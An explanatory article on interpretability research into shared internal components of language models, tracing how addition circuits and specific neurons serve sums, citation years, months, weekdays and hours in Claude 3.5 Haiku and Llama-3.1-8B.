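# Shared internal components and correlated failures in language models

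## What a shared component is and what would make failures correlated

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal features to add two numbers and to predict the year in a journal citation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to compute 6 + 8 and to work out which month comes six months after August.

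A shared component is any internal part of a model that contributes causally to two or more tasks. A fault in one could cause errors on subjects that look unrelated, and changing it to fix one behaviour may also alter another. Measuring how often either happens requires some knowledge of how the model's parts interact.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, predicts the next token, and then repeats the process on the lengthened text. For every token position it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list begins as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then takes the current list as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research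 on model internals, write the outcome as a plain sum (they leave out a rescaling step between layers):

residual stream after layer L = token encoding + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

This additive form makes sharing easy, because once a layer has added a result to the stream, every later layer can use it, whatever the task. It also makes experiments easy, because a researcher can remove one term of the sum and see what changes downstream.

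Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks compute the updates that are added to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention heads have to carry information about Dallas to the last word, where the prediction takes place. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It converts the stream into activity levels for thousands of neurons, passes each level through a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative values to zero), and converts the result back into an update. MLP blocks transform information and often retrieve facts, though their role overlaps with that of attention heads.

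These components differ greatly in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five small models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. With so few large components, almost any two tasks will share some of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also notes that large components play many unrelated roles across ordinary text. Finding that addition and biography both use a particular MLP block is therefore much less informative than finding that they share a small component.

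### Why one neuron can serve several features

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many have therefore turned to studying features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's activity, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6".

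The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions to put them in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, and it is easy to follow with concrete features. Suppose a single number, h, has to record both whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and set

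h = French − dog

A value of 1 then means the text is French, −1 means it mentions a dog, and 0 means neither. This fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two contributions cancel and h is 0. If the features occur independently, each in 1% of texts, that happens in one text out of 10,000 on average. Storing both features in h this way requires a nonlinear readout that treats positive and negative values separately. A linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are.

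Training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Each feature then overlapped with others, so the presence of one looked like the faint presence of its neighbours, an effect the paper calls interference. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

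Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models. A polysemantic neuron does not prove it, as Shi and colleagues show with an example of two features stored at right angles, one per neuron. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, yet the features still do not overlap and no information is lost.

Two tasks can use the same neuron for different reasons. The network may have packed unrelated features into it, in which case problems arise mainly when both features are present at once. Or both tasks may need the same operation. For example, working out a sum and predicting a citation year may both require adding 6 and 9. The term "shared component" covers both situations. A fault in a shared operation seems more likely to cause matching errors, since both tasks would receive the same wrong intermediate result.

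### Ablation, patching and steering

A researcher who sees a feature active during a task has only a hypothesis about what the feature does there. Even elaborate maps of feature connections provide only hypotheses. To draw such maps, Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute network with more interpretable parts. For an 18-layer model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore check what they find by intervening in the original model.

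Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activity to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity rather than to zero, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. An experiment like this shows that the answer depended on the component, but not what the component computes. Removing any sizeable piece of a network also weakens it, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same number and type. If a model scores 90% intact, 45% without the suspected components and 81% without a random set, the drop attributable to the suspected components is 36 points rather than 45. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the component was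 unused, since other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Patching copies internal activity from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Feucht and colleagues used the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April", and copied from the first run into the second only the part of the activity that they believed carried the starting month. If that part does carry the month, the model should now answer the second prompt with December, two months after October. Swaps like this at the input to the MLP block of layer 18 produced the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the information is present at that point and that later layers use it. It doesn't show how the model computed the information, or whether other parts of the model also carry it.

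Steering adds to or scales activity along a chosen direction. In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but a strong enough push may do so through a mechanism the model seldom uses on its own. Barez and colleagues also point out that a direction that turns refusals on and off may be one of several internal representations of refusal.

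### Activity, damage and ordinary failure

Discussions of shared components tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a component is active in two tasks, that damaging it harms performance on both, and that the two tasks' ordinary failures coincide.

A component can be active on a task without the task depending on it, because later layers may ignore what it adds to the stream or other components may supply the same thing. The same can be true of components estimated to be important. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani selected the heads and MLP blocks with the highest estimated importance, then looked for those that recurred across examples. On a Boolean logic task, much the same components recurred, yet zeroing them did little more harm than zeroing a random set. Activity is weaker evidence than recurring estimated importance, so finding that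 a neuron is active in both sums and citations shows very little about what would happen without it.

Even if damaging a shared component impairs several tasks at once, the tasks need not fail together in ordinary use, because their errors may arise in parts they don't share. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 28 neurons lowers accuracy on sums, months, weekdays and hours. But when the undamaged model gave a wrong month, Feucht and colleagues patched its internal activity into an addition prompt and found that the model had computed the right sum in 63% of those trials. In those cases, the error arose later, when the model converted the sum into the name of a month, a step that plain addition doesn't have. The shared addition component is therefore no reason to expect wrong sums to accompany these month errors.

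### What has to vary

Two tasks show correlated failure when they fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict. Measuring this requires a set of cases in which each task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A fixed model that answers one sum and one question about months, with no randomness in its output, gives only one pair of outcomes, so a correlation can't be calculated even if both answers are wrong.

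Asking the same model repeatedly, with random sampling, is of limited help. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) explains that the model's knowledge stays the same from one pass over the questions to the next, so each question has the same chance of a correct answer every time. A gap in that knowledge can lower the success rate on two questions, but it cannot make the model tend to get both right or both wrong on the same pass. Only something that the questions share within a pass can do that.

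So a study has to say what varies, and the choice affects what a correlation would mean:

- **Samples.** Repeated answers from one model mainly reveal effects of the sampling procedure.
- **Prompts.** Different inputs drive a component differently, so it may misfire on some and work on others. The researcher has to pair the tasks in a sensible way, for instance 6 + 8 with six months after August.
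- **Training checkpoints.** These are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The component itself can differ between them, sound in one copy and faulty in another.
- **Models.** Separate models differ in their components, but also in size, training data and much else.
- **Interventions.** Here the experimenter decides how often the component fails. Ablating it in half of the runs may yield a high correlation, which says nothing about how often such a fault occurs in normal use.

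With shared components, the question is whether failures are correlated between tasks, but some studies use "correlated failure" to describe two models answering the same question. For example, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.

A small calculation with checkpoints makes the definition concrete. Suppose tasks A and B each fail in 10% of checkpoints. If the failures are independent, both fail in 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that a faulty shared part breaks both tasks in 5% of checkpoints, and that all other failures are independent. In the remaining 95% of checkpoints each task must fail at a rate of 0.05 / 0.95, about 5.3%, to bring its total to 10%. Joint failure is then

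0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3% of checkpoints. Among the checkpoints where A fails, B fails in more than half. The usual measure of association for two yes-or-no outcomes, the phi correlation, divides the excess over independence by the largest excess possible at these failure rates:

(0.053 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.47

The correlation depends heavily on how often the shared part is at fault. If the overall failure rates stay at 10% but the shared fault occurs in only 0.5% of checkpoints, the correlation falls to about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study with a few dozen checkpoints. The shared part is connected in the same way in both cases, and ablating it would do the same damage.

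Correlated failures don't reliably indicate a shared component either, because other causes can make tasks fail together. The most pervasive is general ability. Ali notes that strong models answer most questions correctly and weak models miss most of them, which is enough to make any two questions correlate across models. The same is true of checkpoints. Suppose that a tenth of them are poorly trained and fail each task 60% of the time, while the others fail each task about 4.4% of the time, and no fault is shared between tasks. Each task still fails in 10% of checkpoints, but the correlation between tasks is 0.31.

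Training data can also make failures correlated. If a corpus contains few old scientific papers, a model may get both the citation years and the terminology of those papers wrong, even if separate components handle them. Tokenisation, the rule that cuts text into tokens, may have the same effect, because a rule that splits long numbers awkwardly affects the input to every task that contains them. Shared prompts can link tasks too, since worked examples placed before a batch of questions influence all the answers. A shared random seed also links answers, because they are all sampled with the same random numbers. A tendency to choose a particular letter in multiple-choice tests can also correlate failures.

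Researchers should still be able to recognise a shared fault by setting aside the checkpoints that have it. In the worked example, the correlation between failures on A and B disappears once the 5% of checkpoints with the faulty part are excluded. If poor training instead affects the two tasks through separate parts, the correlation persists even among checkpoints whose shared part is sound. To apply this test, a researcher has to measure the component's condition in every checkpoint as well as the failures. Even then, poor training might have damaged the component along with much else, so the more direct check is to restore the component alone and see whether both tasks recover.

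## One addition circuit in sums, tables and citation years

Restoring a single component requires knowing what it does, and researchers understand few components as well as those that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model computes 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that one feature the model uses for this sum also helps it complete a journal citation and is active in tables of times and costs.

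### Attribution graphs

Both studies rely on attribution graphs, which are maps of feature connections that each trace a single predicted token. The graphs are built using a substitute network called a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream at every layer and learns to reproduce what the model's MLP blocks add to it. Training penalises it for having many features active at once, which favours features that people can interpret. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

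Its output still differs from the original, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms, or error nodes, that make up the difference. They also hold fixed the weight that each attention head gives to each position. Under these conditions, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

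B's input is the sum of all such influences, and B becomes active if that input passes a threshold. A researcher can work backwards from the predicted token through the features that contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues discard the less influential features, which typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group the remaining features by hand.

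Error nodes have no inputs that a researcher can trace, so any step inside them is hidden. Attention is also held fixed, so a graph may show that information about the number 36 reached the equals sign, but not why an attention head moved it there.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition suits this method because researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each axis. Each plot therefore shows the feature's complete behaviour within this range. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers appears as a stripe, and a feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line. A feature for last digits forms a pattern that repeats every ten squares.

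For 36 + 59, attention heads bring information about both numbers to the equals sign, where most of the computation happens along parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. Features for "add about 57" feed a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". (The labels are approximate because the features respond to blurred ranges of numbers.) Another path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Features for sums ending in 95 combine the two results, with help from a path of intermediate precision, and the model outputs 95.

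Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" a lookup table feature, since it acts like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. The model needs some intermediate step of this kind, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Let f(a, b) be a feature's input when the two numbers are a and b, minus its threshold, so that the feature is active when f is positive. If the feature takes its input directly from separate features for each number, their contributions simply add up, and so

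f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and activates when the total passes a threshold. To detect "the sum is 5", it would have to activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those pairs contain the same contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these would also pass the threshold and wrongly activate the feature. A feature for one particular pair avoids the problem. If "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, only the combination activates it. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then combine the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs whose sums end in 5.

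Interventions in the original model broadly confirmed the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features' activity, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate of "near 92" stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. Doing the same to "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic (6 + 6), so they advise against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the lookup feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

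When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this prompt contained the same features as before, which do add 6 and 9 but use a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding developed separately. Asking a model how it reached a wrong total is therefore a poor way to find the faulty component.

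### The same feature in timings, costs and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature is also active in several passages without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, each row gives the start and end of a period lasting 38 to 39 minutes. One period starts at minute 6, and the feature is active just before the model predicts the end time, minute 45. In a table of business costs, the monthly figure rises by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820, which in thousands is 26 + 9 = 35.

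The third example is a citation to the journal *Polymer*, which gives the volume as 36, the page as 837 and the year as 1995. *Polymer* began in 1960 and its volume number goes up by one each year, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number:

1959 + 36 = 1995

The attribution graph for this prediction contains five groups of features that also appear in plain sums, including "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". These groups combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

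For the timings and costs, the only evidence is that the feature is active where it would be useful. Such evidence can mislead, as Ameisen and colleagues report: judging by text examples alone, they at first thought a feature for "6 plus 9" represented any sum ending in 5. For the citation, Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the model. In one test, they set the lookup feature to −2 times its normal activity. In another, they set it to −1 times its normal activity and activated the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9".

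| Intervention | Most likely years |
|---|---|
| None | 1995 (98.6%) |
| Suppress "6 plus 9" | 1997 (54.8%), 1993 (22.2%), 1998 (8.5%) |
| Replace it with "9 plus 9" | 1998 (66.6%), 1995 (18.2%), 1997 (7.2%) |

Suppressing the feature shows that the prediction depends on it, mostly through its effect on later features for the sum. The swap is more informative because the researchers could work out its specific result in advance. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the year should also end in 8, and it became 1998. Together with the results for 36 + 59, this shows that the model uses the same lookup feature in plain addition and in at least one citation.

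The interventions also indicate what a fault would look like. All the years in the table fall in the 1990s, presumably because the features for rough size and for recent years still work, so a reader would have no reason to doubt any of them.

The graph does not explain how the model recognises that it should add, a question Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work. The citation contains no instruction to add the volume number to the year before the journal's founding. An error at this earlier step could produce a wrong date without any fault in the addition features.

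### When the sum is only a step

In the examples so far, the total is also the next thing to write, but that isn't always the case. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model has to add 4 and 5 but must not output 9. It correctly completes the line with 27.

The graph suggests that a lookup feature for 4 + 5 promotes 9 as the next token, as it would in a plain sum, while another group of features responds to expressions in which a sum is about to be multiplied. This group helps activate the lookup feature for 4 + 5 and another for 3 × 9, and also activates a feature that marks 9 as an intermediate result. The 3 × 9 feature and features for "multiply by 3" and "multiple of 9" all promote 27.

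The feature that marks 9 as intermediate also lowers the probability of 9 as an output. This might be why the model doesn't stop too early, but the effect is weak in the graph, and the strongest suppression of 9 comes from error nodes. So Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether this effect matters in the real model.

With this arrangement, the model can make an error even when every addition feature works properly. If the context features failed to detect the multiplication, the model might answer 9, which is the correct sum but not the answer to the whole problem. Repairing the lookup feature would not fix this error.

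### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each favour certain answers. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For each operation, they took 100 problems that the model solved correctly, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on an unrelated problem. If the component mattered, the replacement moved probability from the correct answer towards the other problem's answer.

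In Llama3-8B, the circuit consists of a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the middle and late layers that produce the answer there. With everything outside the circuit replaced by its average activity, the model kept 96% of its full performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough for high performance.

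Most of these neurons follow rules that a person can state. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond to a range of inputs, a last digit or a remainder after division. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Switching off every neuron that follows a given rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was only partial because some neurons don't respond to all the problems their rule covers and several other rules usually support the same answer.

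Even among the four operations, sharing is limited. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are important for that operation alone.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On the wrong ones, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, even though more neurons, on average, had rules that applied. An ordinary arithmetic error may therefore come from many weak contributions that add up to too little, rather than from one faulty component. Such errors would be less likely to spread to other tasks in a recognisable pattern than errors caused by a fault in one lookup feature.

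Nikankin and colleagues had described an unordered combination of rules, each adding its own support to some answers. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules among the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku and also showed how they connect. In their attribution graphs, rules about the inputs feed lookup features, which feed rules about the total. Other researchers describe much the same computation in terms of repeating number patterns, or Fourier features. Evidence of heuristics does not rule out exact calculation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of a different task, notes that the two may coexist in one model.

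The 2024 study used only bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as expressions, word problems and Python code. They ranked neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Replacing the activity of these shared neurons with average values quickly damaged performance in every format, while replacing that of the same number of random neurons had little effect. These systematic tests add to the earlier evidence of shared arithmetic components, which came from a single citation, but all three formats are openly arithmetical.

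The same study also examined natural failures, using problems that a model solved in one format but got wrong in another. It copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems into bare expressions corrected more than 97% of wrong additions and subtractions and 80–85% of wrong multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

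Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the state of the shared neurons, not from a different circuit. But the neurons themselves may not have been at fault. By those layers, activity from a successful run probably carries much of the correct answer, so copying it could also repair a mistake that began earlier, for instance in reading the numbers. Despite the shared neurons, the model's accuracy on multiplication was 96.9% in code, 75.4% in bare expressions and 65.3% in word problems, so something specific to each format must account for much of the difference. Because the researchers chose problems on which two formats disagreed, their results can't show how often both fail together.

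### Two ways to get the wrong year

Nobody has traced a wrong citation year back through this circuit, so what follows is inference from how the circuit works. Suppose that a model has the wrong base year for *Polymer*, 1962 instead of 1959. For volume 36 it computes

1962 + 36 = 1998

The date is wrong even though the addition is correct. A reader can't spot the error from the citation's form, because the journal, volume and page are all real. Every other *Polymer* citation would also be three years late, but plain sums and citations to other journals would be unaffected. A made-up paper title is a different kind of fabrication because it involves no addition.

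Now suppose that the base year is right but the lookup feature is faulty, so that 6 + 9 produces a last digit of 8, much as in the swap experiment. Volume 36 again comes out as 1998. This time, though, the fault reaches every context that depends on the feature:

| Task | Correct answer | With base year 1962 | With a faulty "6 plus 9" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of *Polymer*, volume 36 | 1995 | 1998 | 1998 |
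| Year of *Polymer*, volume 35 | 1994 | 1997 | 1994 |
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| End of a 39-minute period that starts at minute 6 | 45 | 45 | 48 |

A wrong year for volume 36 could come from either a wrong base year or a faulty lookup feature. Checking volume 35 can distinguish the two, because its year requires 5 + 9, which doesn't use that feature. A wrong base year makes errors cluster by journal, while a faulty lookup feature makes them cluster by last digit across otherwise unrelated subjects.

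The last column probably overstates the fault's effect by assuming that it always determines the answer. After the swap, the model still gave 1995 a probability of 18.2%, and the ablations by Nikankin and colleagues suggest that other rules can partly make up for a missing one. The fault would also be easy to overlook because it affects only two of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 6 with 9 and 9 with 6. Accuracy on randomly chosen sums would therefore fall by about two percentage points. A study looking for correlated failures would have to match its sums and citations by last digit, or unrelated errors would hide the effect.

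We also don't know how closely real faults would resemble this one. The lookup feature belongs to the substitute network, and a fault in the original model might affect only part of that feature or extend well beyond it. The interventions were larger than switching the feature off, and Ameisen and colleagues typically apply such changes in whichever layers give the strongest effect. Lindsey and colleagues present their findings as claims about specific examples, and the citation experiment used one prompt in one model. Reuse could also be wider than they observed, because the substitute network sometimes splits one function among several features, which hides the overlap between tasks.

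Researchers could separate the two causes by taking citation years that the model gets wrong without any intervention and correcting the founding-year features and the lookup feature one at a time.

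## The same neurons for adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues ran a similar check on calendar questions. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers wrongly without intervention and tested whether the model had still computed the right sum. They first had to establish that the model adds at all when asked which month comes six months after August, because earlier work suggested it might do something else.

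### A circle of months

To find the month six months after August, a model could step through the months one at a time, and some models have attention heads that move one item along a sequence. A model could also move around a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent the months in a circle. Plotted on two suitable axes, the internal activity for the twelve names forms a circle in calendar order, and the weekdays form their own circle. On this account, adding six months would be half a turn.

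Engels and colleagues supported the idea by intervening in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They moved the starting day or month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the layer's activity at that word with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activity at that word.

Feucht and colleagues looked for the ring at the last token of the prompt, where Llama-3.1-8B combines the starting month with the number of months to add. The ring is easy to find at the word "August", but at the last token it does not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer is already present after layer 18. The model therefore seems to use the ring to represent the starting month and the final answer, but not to calculate the answer. The earlier interventions are compatible with this, because changing the starting month changes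 the answer however the model calculates it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B consists of seven separate states rather than a continuous circle. When they moved the model's activity around the ring in equal steps, its output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Adding a time of day to the prompt shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. A model could still calculate by jumping from one state to another, so this result does not by itself rule out a calculation on the ring.

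According to Feucht and colleagues, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

### Numbers as angles

The addition does involve circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. A circle with period T gives each number n an angle:

angle = 360° × n / T

With a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 all have the same angle, so the angle gives the last digit. With a period of 2, all even numbers are at one point on the circle and all odd numbers are at the opposite point. Researchers call the sines and cosines of these angles Fourier features. Feucht and colleagues found Fourier features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama-3.1-8B.

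To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle separately. "Four hours after 18:00" requires 18 + 4:

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, the same as 144° | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, the same as 72° | Last digit 2 |

These results fit 22, but also 2, 12 and 32. Of the circles with longer periods, the one with period 20 rules out 12 and 32, and the one with period 50 rules out 2.

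A circle with period 100 could distinguish every number from 0 to 99 on its own. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 22 into 21 or 23. On the circle with period 2, 21 and 23 are both 180 degrees away from 22. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that long periods give the approximate size of the answer, and short ones pick out the exact number.

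They tested this in a version of GPT-2 XL they had further trained on addition. When they removed the long periods from the output of the MLP blocks, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. When they removed the short periods from the output of the attention layers, the errors were smaller than 6. A fault in one group of periods can therefore produce a recognisable pattern of errors, which would help researchers spot the same fault in different tasks. Some errors show such a pattern even when nothing has been removed. In GPT-J, an older open model, 93% of the wrong answers on these sums were off by a multiple of 10.

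Other models represent numbers in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for the number's size. In GPT-J, the helix accounted well for addition and for subtracting 23. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions, so those tasks may rely on more than the helix.

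Finding Fourier features in a model does not prove that the model uses them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger pattern with period 10, but a simple classifier did no better than chance at reading a number's last digit from the LSTM's representations. The classifier did well on the transformer's. Feucht and colleagues therefore had to intervene in Llama-3.1-8B to show that it uses these circles in calendar questions.

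### Finding the sum inside the model

At each position, the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and no single one of them has to stand for "August" or "14". A method called distributed alignment search looks for combinations that do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, x and y, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and determines whether both are true. It has two internal values:

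p = 0.94x − 0.34y

q = 0.34x + 0.94y

The network's output is "true" if p + q is greater than 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks p stores the first input. To test this, they run the network on (1, 1) and copy p, which is 0.60, into a run on (0, 1), where q is 0.94. If p stored the first input, both inputs would now count as true. But p + q is only 1.54, so the output is still "false".

The test fails because p and q each mix the two inputs, just as rotating a graph by 20 degrees mixes its axes. Rotating back by 20 degrees recovers x and y exactly, and copying the first recovered value does produce "true".

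Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation from examples. For the starting month, Feucht and colleagues looked for eight directions in the residual stream. Copying only the activity along these directions from one prompt to another should change the answer as if only the starting month had changed. Keeping the model fixed, they trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested them on 512 others, all made from questions the model answers correctly. They repeated this for the number of months to add and for the answer, and separately for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

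Just before the MLP block of layer 18, copying the starting point gave the predicted answer in 93% of tests for months, 99% for weekdays and 94% for hours. The study's main text gives all three figures as above 95%, but its detailed results are slightly lower for months and hours. Immediately after the block, the figure for months was about 80 percentage points lower, and copying the answer now worked in 85% of tests for months, 98% for weekdays, 94% for hours and 97% for plain sums. The block evidently takes in the two inputs and produces the result in all four tasks. The inputs were harder to separate in plain sums, with success rates of 62% and 64%, which suggests the model has already partly combined them.

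One block contains thousands of neurons, so four tasks could use the same block without sharing any neurons. The training also searches for directions that make copying work, so copying within one task succeeds partly because of the search. Copying between tasks is a harder test because the search did not optimise for it.

### Swapping sums and months

Feucht and colleagues first copied activity from plain sums into calendar questions, using only the directions they had found for the answers to the two tasks. If the activity for 6 + 8 is copied into any question about months, the model should reply "February", because the 14th month counting from January is February of the next year. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer in at least 40% of cases for each of the three calendar tasks. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy.

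In the opposite direction, they copied activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and the model's answer became 14. More than 60% of such swaps from questions about months gave the predicted number, and none gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the swap. So at layer 18 the activity still represents the sum rather than the month.

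The success rate includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds in calendar questions, so activity from those questions would not specify the hundreds digit when used in a plain sum.

Weekdays fit this pattern less well. Copying from a weekday question into a sum gave numbers that were 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 rather than day 1. In another experiment, counting Saturday as 0, and so Monday as 2, gave the best results. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

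The other experiment tested the Fourier features directly. The researchers trained simple readouts of the angles only on plain sums, then used them to change the angles during calendar questions. For example, "four months after March" has a sum of 7 (4 + 3), so setting the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, such changes moved the answers to their targets in all the tasks.

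But this required making the circles ten times larger than normal, and the results varied between prompts. Steering worked well on "seven months after January" but mostly failed on "three months after January". For this reason, Goodfire, the interpretability company that took part in the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The swaps between tasks are better evidence of what the model normally does because they copied activity at its natural size.

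### The 28 neurons

Each neuron in an MLP block adds activity to the residual stream along a fixed direction. To find the neurons that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues compared the direction of every neuron in layer 18 with the directions they had found for the answer:

score = length of the part that lies along the answer directions / full length

The score is 1 if the neuron writes only along the answer directions and 0 if it writes only at right angles to them. For plain sums, which have 16 answer directions, a random neuron would score about 0.06. Feucht and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.4 by eye.

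This left 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Except for one hours neuron, every neuron in the other three sets was also in the addition set. The addition neurons missing from the months and weekdays sets have longer periods, which matter less when sums are small.

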